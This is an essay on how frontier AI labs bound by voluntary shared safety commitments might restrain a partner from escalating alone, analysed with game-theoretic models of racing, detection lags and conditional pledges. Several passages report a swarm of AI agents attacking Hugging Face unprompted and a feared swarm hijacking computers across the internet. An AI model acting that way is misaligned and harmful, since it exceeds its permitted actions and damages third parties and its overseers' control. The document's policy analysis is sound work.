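# Restraining a partner lab from acting alone under shared AI safety commitments

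## The shared commitments and what it means for a partner to escalate

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Since 2023 the leading frontier labs have made several shared safety commitments, either by signing the same text or by publicly matching a rival's pledge. Labs that share a commitment are partners in it, but they still compete for customers, staff and investors. Each therefore has reason to worry that a partner might train or release a more dangerous model while the others hold back, or rewrite the rules in its own favour.

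Alliances, cartels and professional bodies have long had to restrain their own members. The problem is new for AI companies, and no settled literature covers it. As of 4 December 2026, no binding pact of this kind between labs is publicly known, so anyone judging whether one could work has to reason from voluntary pledges, game theory, and the record of states and industries that tried to police themselves.

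### The commitments, from 2023 to December 2026

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members use it to fund safety research and compare practices, but it has no authority over what they train or sell.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds above which it would consider the risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. But each company writes its own thresholds, judges for itself whether a model has reached one, and can revise the framework later.

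By the summer of 2026, concern had shifted from thresholds to speed. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,171 employees of frontier labs ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement commits no company to anything. They argue that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical or political means to slow everyone at once.

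Amodei turned the request into a plan on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for it. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors which then do the same; he thinks this has begun across the industry. The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. His plan has three steps:

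1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether the lab keeps its promises during training as well as at release.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

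Anthropic committed to only the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This made the first step a shared commitment, though a loose one. The second and third steps remain proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) repeated them, reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and added an outline for legislation.

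The nearest thing to a common text among the leading American labs is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain.) Trump signed it together with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk, whose AI company appears in reports as xAI, SpaceXAI or simply SpaceX. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised to build:

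- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and in use, especially around cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing from outside;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they find.

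The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards. None of these commitments has legal force. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* points out that the one-page document sets no consequence for a company that ignores it. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

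The promises had no dates for two months, until officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set some. According to the White House statement quoted by the broadcaster CNA, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor, and announce a process for introducing the internal controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and an independent board committee is to meet and review compliance with the Accord. The companies "committed" to the minimum standards but only "will aim to" hold the board review. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding accord. The deadlines let outsiders notice when a company is late, but what happens to a late company is still unsettled,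 as it was in September.

### Three ways for a partner to act alone

A unilateral escalation is one partner's decision, made without the others, to train, use or release something that the shared commitment is meant to hold back. Examples include passing a capability level and releasing a model early. A partner can also escalate by changing the terms of the commitment, even if it leaves its models alone.

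Suppose the partners agree that no lab will let its models design and train a successor from start to finish until outside evaluators have approved the alignment tests. One lab does it anyway, inside its own data centre, and releases nothing. It has passed a capability level alone. This is the event that worries Amodei most, even though customers see no new product and rivals have nothing to test.

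Early release is easier to see. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks, then added another 150 organisations in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). No agreement with other labs governed either decision. If the labs had agreed to restrict every model of that strength, a partner that sold an equivalent to the general public would be escalating. A partner that added 150 customers without asking anyone would arguably be escalating too.

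The Accord leaves room for a lab to change the terms on its own. Each signatory must hire an external auditor, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text establishes no common auditor or testing method. A company could let its auditor examine only finished models, keep the training process closed, and announce that it had complied, though its partners might have understood the promise quite differently. A lab that imposes its own threshold, exception or reading has set unilateral terms. This is the hardest of the three to call a breach, because the lab never leaves the agreement.

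Labs disagree about which of these acts should count as escalation. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that, after Amodei's essay, Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. On that view only release matters, whereas on Amodei's a lab can do the damage before it releases anything, since recursive self-improvement happens inside the lab. Two partners could therefore both endorse "pacing" and still disagree about whether a given act is harmless or a betrayal.

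Accidents do not count as escalation in the sense used here. The Hugging Face attack, for example, was a failure of control, because OpenAI's agents chose targets that nobody had assigned them. But partners can be unable to tell a reckless decision from a bad accident for weeks, and they may have to respond before they know which it was.

Most of what partners fear would not break any existing commitment. The four layers of the Accord set no limits on capability or speed. Companies did promise in the Seoul commitments to stop at a certain threshold, but each company sets its own.

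### Checks inside the group, and pressure from outside it

Some restraints on a lab don't depend on its partners. Governments can legislate or inspect. Trump signed an order on frontier models in June 2026, which Anthropic and OpenAI both called an important step, and California passed a law on audit standards in September. Voters can also restrain labs. The News International cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which three-quarters of Americans thought AI firms had not done enough to prevent major damage. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the Accord's auditors to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders, which would give the government a role in the Accord's own checks.

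A group of labs has three checks of its own.

- A **conditional commitment** is a promise that binds only if stated others do something, or refrain from it. "We will not train past this level as long as none of you does" is the simplest form.
- **Joint review** means that partners, or outsiders whom the partners accept, examine each lab's models and practices. Its main use is to shorten the detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery by the others.
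- A **withdrawal threat** is a partner's warning that it will leave the shared commitment if another does not comply.

A condition on a commitment has no effect if nobody can tell whether it holds, so it needs review, and review changes little unless a bad finding has consequences for the offender. Withdrawing from the commitments is an awkward penalty, because the lab that carries out the threat drops its own safeguards to punish another lab for doing the same.

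The Accord has almost none of these mechanisms. Its opening principle is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each signatory's promise stands whether or not the others keep theirs, the auditors report to the board of the company they audit, and partners have no right under the text to see one another's results. The signatories have to deal with each other directly only at the regular meetings on standards. Amodei's first step goes further, because embedded evaluators report incidents and verify commitments. A second lab could rely on their findings if it trusted the evaluators and could read their reports.

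### Two games

Whether such checks can work depends on what a lab would do if it knew its partners were holding back. It might escalate or hold back too, and game theory has a standard model for each case. In both tables below, labs A and B choose at the same time whether to hold back or escalate. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the basic point.

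The first game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which escalating alone is the best outcome a lab can get.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A escalates** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by escalating and 3 by holding back. If B escalates, A gets 1 by escalating and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by escalating whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both escalate and get 1 when they could have had 3 by both holding back. Trust does not help, because a lab that is certain its partner will hold back still does better by escalating.

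The second game is named after a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can catch a hare alone. Its payoffs are the same as in the first table, except that escalating alone now brings 2 instead of 4.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A escalates** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

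Now A prefers to hold back if B does, and to escalate if B does. Both outcomes are stable, and which one the labs reach depends on what they expect of each other. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 3*p* to A, and escalating is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so A holds back when *p* is above one half. Restraint is more fragile in larger groups. With six labs, if one lab escalating is enough to spoil the result, A needs a better-than-even chance that all five others will hold back. If their choices are independent, that takes about 87 per cent confidence in each of them.

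In a stag hunt, joint review can be enough, because a lab that is convinced the others are holding back has its own reason to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, that lab would still gain by escalating, so its partners have to change the payoffs. In the tables, a penalty of two points for escalating alone turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

The labs' own statements do not settle which game they are in. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", but that fits both games, since holding back alone has a payoff of 0 in both tables. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps create common knowledge that coordination may be needed, a reason that fits the stag hunt. The commercial facts suggest the other game. ABC News describes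 Anthropic and OpenAI as heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, which raises the prize for being ahead.

Whether a partner escalates probably depends largely on how dangerous it believes its next model to be. A lab that expects a runaway system to ruin everyone, itself included, has little to gain by building it first, while a lab that thinks the danger is exaggerated sees a chance to win a market. Two partners can therefore sign the same text with different incentives, and the cautious one has to guess whether the other shares its view of the danger.

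### Who wants pacing, and who does not

Support for coordinated pacing is wide but uneven among the heads of the labs. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all spoke up for Amodei's proposal. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how alignment fails, but makes sense now, when an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little advantage. His support is conditional, though, as he argues that American companies should not slow down while Chinese labs are free to advance, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

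Trump rejected the slowdown outright; Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". If AI determines which country leads, waiting gives China more time. His signing the Accord was consistent with that view, because it calls for every company to check itself but does not call for any to slow down. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg spoke at the White House in favour of layered audits and building public confidence. A signatory can want both whether or not it wants the industry to slow down.

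Others distrust the people who would do the pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous and that regulation can change its direction, but he objects to the industry policing itself and notes that the company proposing the rules is currently winning the race. Competitors who agree to limit how fast they improve their products look much like a cartel, and the leading firms have the most to gain because the limits would preserve their lead. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* made a similar charge about countries, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Altman answered that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before it works on safety, which is plainly true of hiring an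 evaluator but much less clearly true of an agreement among rivals on how fast to go.

A last group thinks an arrangement among companies is too small for the problem. Team Human, a campaign launched in the autumn of 2026, demands an international agreement to slow AI down, and some critics want to stop the technology entirely. Amodei considers a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits would be lost, and compliance with a full global pause would be extremely hard to verify. The blogger Zvi makes a different objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks the safety standard Anthropic wants its rivals to copy is itself "woefully inadequate", and that Anthropic's race to stay in front draws the others into racing as well. If he is right, the partners could hold one another to an agreed standard perfectly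 and still build AI they cannot control.

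## Working out what a partner gains by acting alone

A partner that escalates gains something, such as customers, investment or a model that helps build the next one. For a check to work, the partner must lose more from it than it gains by escalating. A lab's accounts don't show the size of that gain, but game theory identifies which quantities matter and how far one can offset another.

### The gain, the penalty and the delay

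The prisoner's dilemma above is played once, but labs face the choice again every month, so a lab that escalates today can lose its partners' restraint later. A lab's monthly payoff is *T* if it escalates alone, *R* if everyone complies, *P* if everyone races and *S* if it complies alone, with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. The discount factor *d* is the value the lab puts today on a payoff of 1 next month, and *k* is the detection lag in months.

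Suppose that the partners, once they discover a breach, race for good. Complying for ever is worth *R*/(1 − *d*). Escalating brings *T* for the *k* months before discovery and *P* in every month after it, which is worth [*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *Pd*ᵏ]/(1 − *d*). Compliance pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

*S* drops out because the other partners suffer it, though it matters to a lab deciding whether to join at all.

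If *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If partners find a breach within a month, compliance holds for any lab with a discount factor *d* of at least 0.5. If they need three months, *d*³ must be at least 0.5, so *d* must be at least about 0.79. A patient lab with *d* = 0.95 meets both thresholds. With a three-month lag, in present value, it gains about 5.7 by escalating and loses about 34.3 in later cooperation.

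That comfortable margin assumes the race never ends. Suppose instead that each month there is a chance *h* that some lab ends the race by getting so far ahead that its rivals can no longer hurt it. Future payoffs then count for less because the labs may never reach them, so *d*(1 − *h*) replaces *d*.

| Detection lag | Lowest *d* for compliance if the race never ends | Highest monthly chance of an end, at *d* = 0.95 |
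|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.50 | 47% |
| 3 months | 0.79 | 16% |
| 6 months | 0.89 | 6% |

With a three-month lag, compliance fails once the monthly chance rises above roughly 16 per cent. Even that ceiling is generous, because it assumes that escalating does not improve a lab's odds of being the winner. Suppose a lab in a two-lab race wins with probability 75 per cent in the months when it secretly escalates and 50 per cent otherwise. If the prize is 60, which is what complying for ever is worth at *d* = 0.95, the ceiling falls to just under 10 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the payoffs.

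A lab that can foresee the end has an even stronger motive to act alone. With a three-month detection lag, a breach in the last three months goes unpunished. Partners who foresee this have less reason to hold back in the month before, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier month. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Because the models speed up their own development, the first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three, so a three-month lag would hide the whole second half.

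### When the escalating lab shares the danger

The formula leaves out the possibility that escalation ends in disaster for every lab, including the one that escalates. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes this risk central to a model of two firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk losing all future profits. A firm can hide its progress until deployment, so the detection lag is the time between building a system and deploying it.

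If the risk is low, pacing fails however short the lag is, because each firm gains more from racing for ever than from pacing for ever. If the risk is high enough, pacing can survive any lag. At levels of risk in between, it survives only while the lag stays below a ceiling, *L*\*. They suggest that embedded evaluators could help by showing a firm's internal progress to its rival before deployment.

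Their model also reveals a weakness in the simple formula, under which a lab that gets caught goes straight to *P*, level with everyone else. In their model, the lab keeps the lead it built in secret. If safety advances at half the labs' top speed and the lag is six months, the escalating lab is three months of full-speed work ahead when its rival finds out, and the rival cannot catch up by racing. Such a lasting lead raises the temptation above any value in the table.

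Gan tries to explain what tempts a lab to act alone. In his model, three labs share a risk of catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning, and a year's head start over two level rivals raises it from a third to 55 per cent. In his main scenario, the labs race and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. That probability falls to 33 per cent if each lab counts all the danger its own research creates instead of a third of it, and to 12 per cent if arriving early no longer helps to win the prize. On these numbers, the wish to beat the other labs adds more to the risk than indifference to the harm they would suffer.

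The result follows partly from Gan's assumption that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, because he set the pull of the prize to produce that figure. In the baseline, two labs spend 11 per cent of their computing power on research, three spend 50 and four spend 95, the most the model allows. This pattern depends on his choice to hold the industry's total danger fixed as labs join. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, individual labs may slow down as the group grows, though the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

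### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race among *n* teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

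If no team knows anyone's capability, each chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Doubling either the enmity or the number of teams therefore halves safety, unless safety was already at its maximum. Cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning, but the team values winning over losing only to the extent that it minds a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Gan's model supports an extreme form of technology sharing. If every lab immediately published its capability findings, none could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace they would choose jointly. In practice, labs publish late and incompletely, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

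Their more surprising result is that knowledge of capabilities can raise the risk. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
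| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

This seems to count against joint review, which would tell partners about one another's models. But the comparison in which knowledge appears to do the most harm starts from teams that don't know even their own capabilities. That may have described AI research in 2013, as Armstrong and colleagues argued, but a frontier lab in 2026 tests its own models constantly. The realistic comparison is between the last two columns, where sharing information raises the risk of disaster in some rows and lowers it in others. It lowers the risk in the bottom row, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners matters a lot.

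The distribution of capabilities in the model also matters. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, notes that it draws them from a uniform distribution. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level rises with its lead over second place. In races where teams without this knowledge would take some risk, having it makes the leader safer if the lead exceeds µ/*n*. The average lead in a uniform draw is µ/(*n* + 1), slightly below that threshold. With two teams, knowledge makes the leader safer in only a quarter of races, but that quarter would include labs that knew one of them was well ahead.

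The third assumption, that each team chooses its safety level once and nobody can respond to another team's choice, matters most for a group of partners. Partners in a continuing agreement can respond if they have information about each other's conduct. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's capability reveals how fast it has been going, so seeing it sooner helps to sustain pacing. Armstrong and colleagues therefore give a reason to be careful about showing labs how close they are to each other, but no reason to hide whether labs have kept their promises.

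Faster detection of conduct can also backfire in a different way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which each firm decides when to permanently stop developing and learns of its rival's stop after a delay. If the delay is long enough, racing for ever can be self-enforcing. But each firm would prefer to stop second, and when the delay is short, it loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. If the firms have only moderate trust that the rival will ever stop, a modest improvement in detection can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, and only a larger improvement restores it. A reporting scheme that slightly shortens the delay could therefore leave every lab waiting for the others.

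The models also differ on who is likely to break away. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when information is public, the danger comes from a leader with a close rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind tended towards unsafe choices. The experiment was short, the players risked only their own payoffs, and the finding came from exploratory analysis, so it is weak evidence about labs. But it suggests that partners should watch whoever has just lost ground as well as whoever is in front.

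### Five conditions for cooperation, in the labs of 2026

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, identify five things that make a company more willing to cooperate on safety: high trust that others will cooperate, a large shared gain if everyone does (a high *R*), a small loss if it cooperates and the others don't (a higher *S*), little to gain from cheating (a low *T*), and a serious shared loss if everyone cheats (a low *P*).

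The heads of labs express more trust in each other than their agreements justify. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Amodei also said he would prefer that, but called an enforceable agreement "very hard". In a stag hunt, we would expect labs to be willing to stop if everyone else did. But that willingness is easy to express, and a lab that planned to escalate would have good reason to express it too.

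If labs use the extra time to learn how to keep powerful models under control, everyone benefits, and investors in the lab that waited collect only a small part of that benefit. They would bear more of the risk if it waited alone. A lab that holds back a model before its stock market listing has to explain to prospective shareholders why a rival is growing faster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that companies already listed are under pressure too, because quarterly results leave little room for safety work that takes months, and when one company cuts its testing, others feel they must match it. The paper doesn't measure this pressure, but the formula shows how it could matter. If the need for two or three good quarters pushed a lab's monthly discount factor down to 0.75, compliance would fail with a three-month lag even if nobody could ever settle the race.

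What a partner gains by cheating depends on the kind of escalation. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder between close rivals, since a small lead is then worth more, and early leaders can secure scarce staff and chips. But they also note that companies arriving second often do better than pioneers. Revenue gained by an early release may not last. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that many users have moved from the expensive frontier models to cheaper ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and these users could easily switch again. Recursive self-improvement offers a more durable gain and raises the monthly chance that someone wins the race outright. It is also the hardest kind of escalation for partners to detect, so the temptation to cheat is greatest where detection takes longest.

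The attack on Hugging Face made the shared downside easier to picture. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If partners believe him, *P* falls. Lowering it from 1 to −1 in the worked example raises the ceiling on the monthly chance from 16 to 27 per cent. A lab that thinks he exaggerates keeps its old payoffs, and Askell and colleagues warn that such differences also make the cautious labs less trusting, because they expect the others to cheat.

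They are more hopeful about repeated dealings than about a single encounter, because repetition lets companies reward and punish each other. But they add that very rapid progress would make development more like a one-shot game. That was a minor point in 2019, but it is the main problem if Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has begun.

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practice, in what he calls a race to the top. His best example is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. In the terms used above, these effects reward a lab each month for safety, so *R* rises.

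Amodei's evidence for this is his own account of thousands of recruits to his company, and he offers no comparison that would separate this effect from public pressure or a rival's own concern. Zvi finds the hiring story plausible but suspects that candidates mention the practices Anthropic is known for in order to look like a good fit, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about them. Amodei also concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Zvi replies that it also works from second place, so a lab can set an example without racing to be first.

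The greater difficulty in restraining a partner is that recruits and customers can reward only what they see. With a three-month lag, *d* = 0.95 and a 20 per cent monthly chance that someone settles the race, compliance fails without a reputational bonus. A bonus that a lab loses as soon as it breaks the rules must be worth about 0.25 a month to restore compliance, or about 0.56 if the lab keeps collecting it until its partners find out. Hiring pressure may well persuade a rival to publish a risk report or admit an evaluator. It would do much less to prevent a training run that nobody outside the lab knows about, although the lab's own researchers would know, and some might leave.

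### Labs outside the group

All this assumes that the labs able to win the race belong to the group. A lab outside it keeps racing whatever the partners do, and they cannot punish it by withdrawing restraint it never benefited from. It adds to the monthly chance that someone settles the race. It can also take customers from labs that hold back. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes Chinese models, which are often far cheaper, as a threat to Anthropic's and OpenAI's market share. If an outsider reduced *R* from 3 to 2.5 and changed nothing else, the ceiling in the three-month example would drop from 16 to 10 per cent.

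Chinese labs show little interest in joining. According to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, they released sixteen models in one month after Amodei's appeal, and an engineer at DeepSeek rejected pacing because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. Tom's Hardware reports that the state newspaper *China Daily* likened the American labs' plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

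How much this matters depends on how far behind Chinese labs are. Amodei's estimates have ranged from roughly six months to a year. In early 2025 he wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, according to Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"*. The site gentic.news later credited him with a twelve-month timeline for Chinese labs, though that is weak, second-hand evidence. Anthropic's essay on two scenarios for 2028 describes them as "not far behind" on model intelligence. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, which gives it a reason to stress how close the race is.

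Independent estimates from 2026 are broadly similar. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that the best Chinese models trail "by several months or more". ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the gap at six to seven months, at the short end of Amodei's range. It adds that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs could not train on American models' outputs or copy methods American labs have already proved. Thanh Niên's *Anthropic cho rằng Mỹ có thể dẫn trước Trung Quốc 2 năm* cites Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer now at Peking University, who believes China is falling further behind because it lacks good data and advanced chips.

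These figures give a partner a legitimate reason to object to some slowdowns. Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, yet he hopes pacing will provide an extra year or two, which is longer than the six or seven months ChinaTalk measures. If Chinese progress continued at its present rate, a partner could fairly argue that a slowdown of that length would give up the lead. ChinaTalk answers that Chinese progress would slow, because Chinese labs would have less to learn from. If following American labs puts them six months further along than they would otherwise be, and American labs hold each new model back for six months longer, the gap may hardly change. Limits on computing power or on automated research would reduce the lead by more, though probably not eliminate it.

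By the same reasoning, China is a poor excuse for releasing a model early, because the release gives Chinese labs something new to copy and so helps them catch up. The excuse is harder to dismiss for internal training, which gives less away. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that the worry is more psychological than technical, and that people feed it by mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements. A partner looking for an excuse can therefore always find another sign that China is catching up. A release clause tied to China's progress would invite the same abuse unless the partners had agreed beforehand on the size of the gap and who measures it.

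## Writing commitments that depend on what the others do

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it will manage catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise applied regardless of what other labs did. Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

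Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer stops to improve its safeguards while others carry on without them, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it would do only if they did the same. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic calls this change "massive", because Anthropic could have written the condition into the policy from the start. The critic is right about the size of the change, but if labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's reasoning is also sound. In that case, the wording of the condition determines what a partner would lose by escalating.

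### Going first, or following

A lab can hold back unconditionally and hope that the others follow. Anthropic took this approach with embedded evaluators in September, when Amodei also called on governments to make other labs match it. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier lab to promise the same. The blog Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI named no numeric threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

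These steps all stay in place if a rival escalates, so they give it no reason to hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one lab holds back whatever happens, its partner keeps getting 4 by escalating. In the stag hunt, a partner escalates only because it expects others to, so one lab that is certain to hold back may be enough to change its mind.

A lab can limit its loss by going first only temporarily. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends something similar for countries. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the pause is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. The possibility that research will resume gives the other side a reason to negotiate. Anthropic's six-week delay puts no such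 pressure on its rivals, because when the delay ends depends only on Anthropic's own safety work.

A matching pledge is a promise to do what a rival has already done, like Altman's promise to follow Anthropic on embedded evaluators. Anthropic made a standing pledge of this kind in February. If a competitor adopts a safeguard that reduces risk significantly more than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do at least as well, though it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime. This may encourage a partner considering a burdensome precaution, since its rival will soon take on the same burden. But the pledge doesn't penalize a partner that escalates, and two labs that have promised only to match can wait indefinitely for each other to act first.

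OpenAI made its oldest conditional commitment in its 2018 Charter. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. By artificial general intelligence it meant highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the promise lowers enmity, because a lab that plans to help the winner has less reason to cut corners to beat it. It also gives the leader a reason to stay careful, since a reckless leader would not qualify for help. But OpenAI alone would judge the leader's values and chances, so no leader could count on the promise.

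The promise may no longer be in force, so a partner would be unwise to rely on it. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had published new principles without it, but the Charter was still on the company's website in June with the clause intact.

### Signing together

Five hypothetical labs are considering a shared limit. A and B will each join if at least one other lab does. C will join if two others do, D if three do, and E never will.

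If nobody has joined, nobody wants to, because even A and B need one partner. If A, B, C and D have all joined, each has three partners and wants to stay. These are the only two stable situations. For example, if only A and B have joined, C has the two partners it needs, and once C joins, D has the three it needs.

At the start, no lab has joined the commitment. A could join alone, and B would follow, then C, then D. But A has to be right that B needs only one partner. If B needs two, then B, C and D all stay out, and A is the only lab holding back.

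A clause about when the agreement takes effect removes that risk. Suppose the agreement binds nobody until four labs have signed, much as treaties such as the Montreal Protocol take effect only after enough countries ratify them. Even D, the most reluctant of the four, can then sign first. If fewer than three others sign, D isn't bound. If three others sign, the agreement D wanted takes effect. None of the four can end up worse off by signing, so the clause leads all four to join. "Nobody signs" is still an equilibrium, because one signature alone changes nothing, but each lab would have to pass up an option that could only help it. A clause that required five signatures, however, would let E block the agreement forever.

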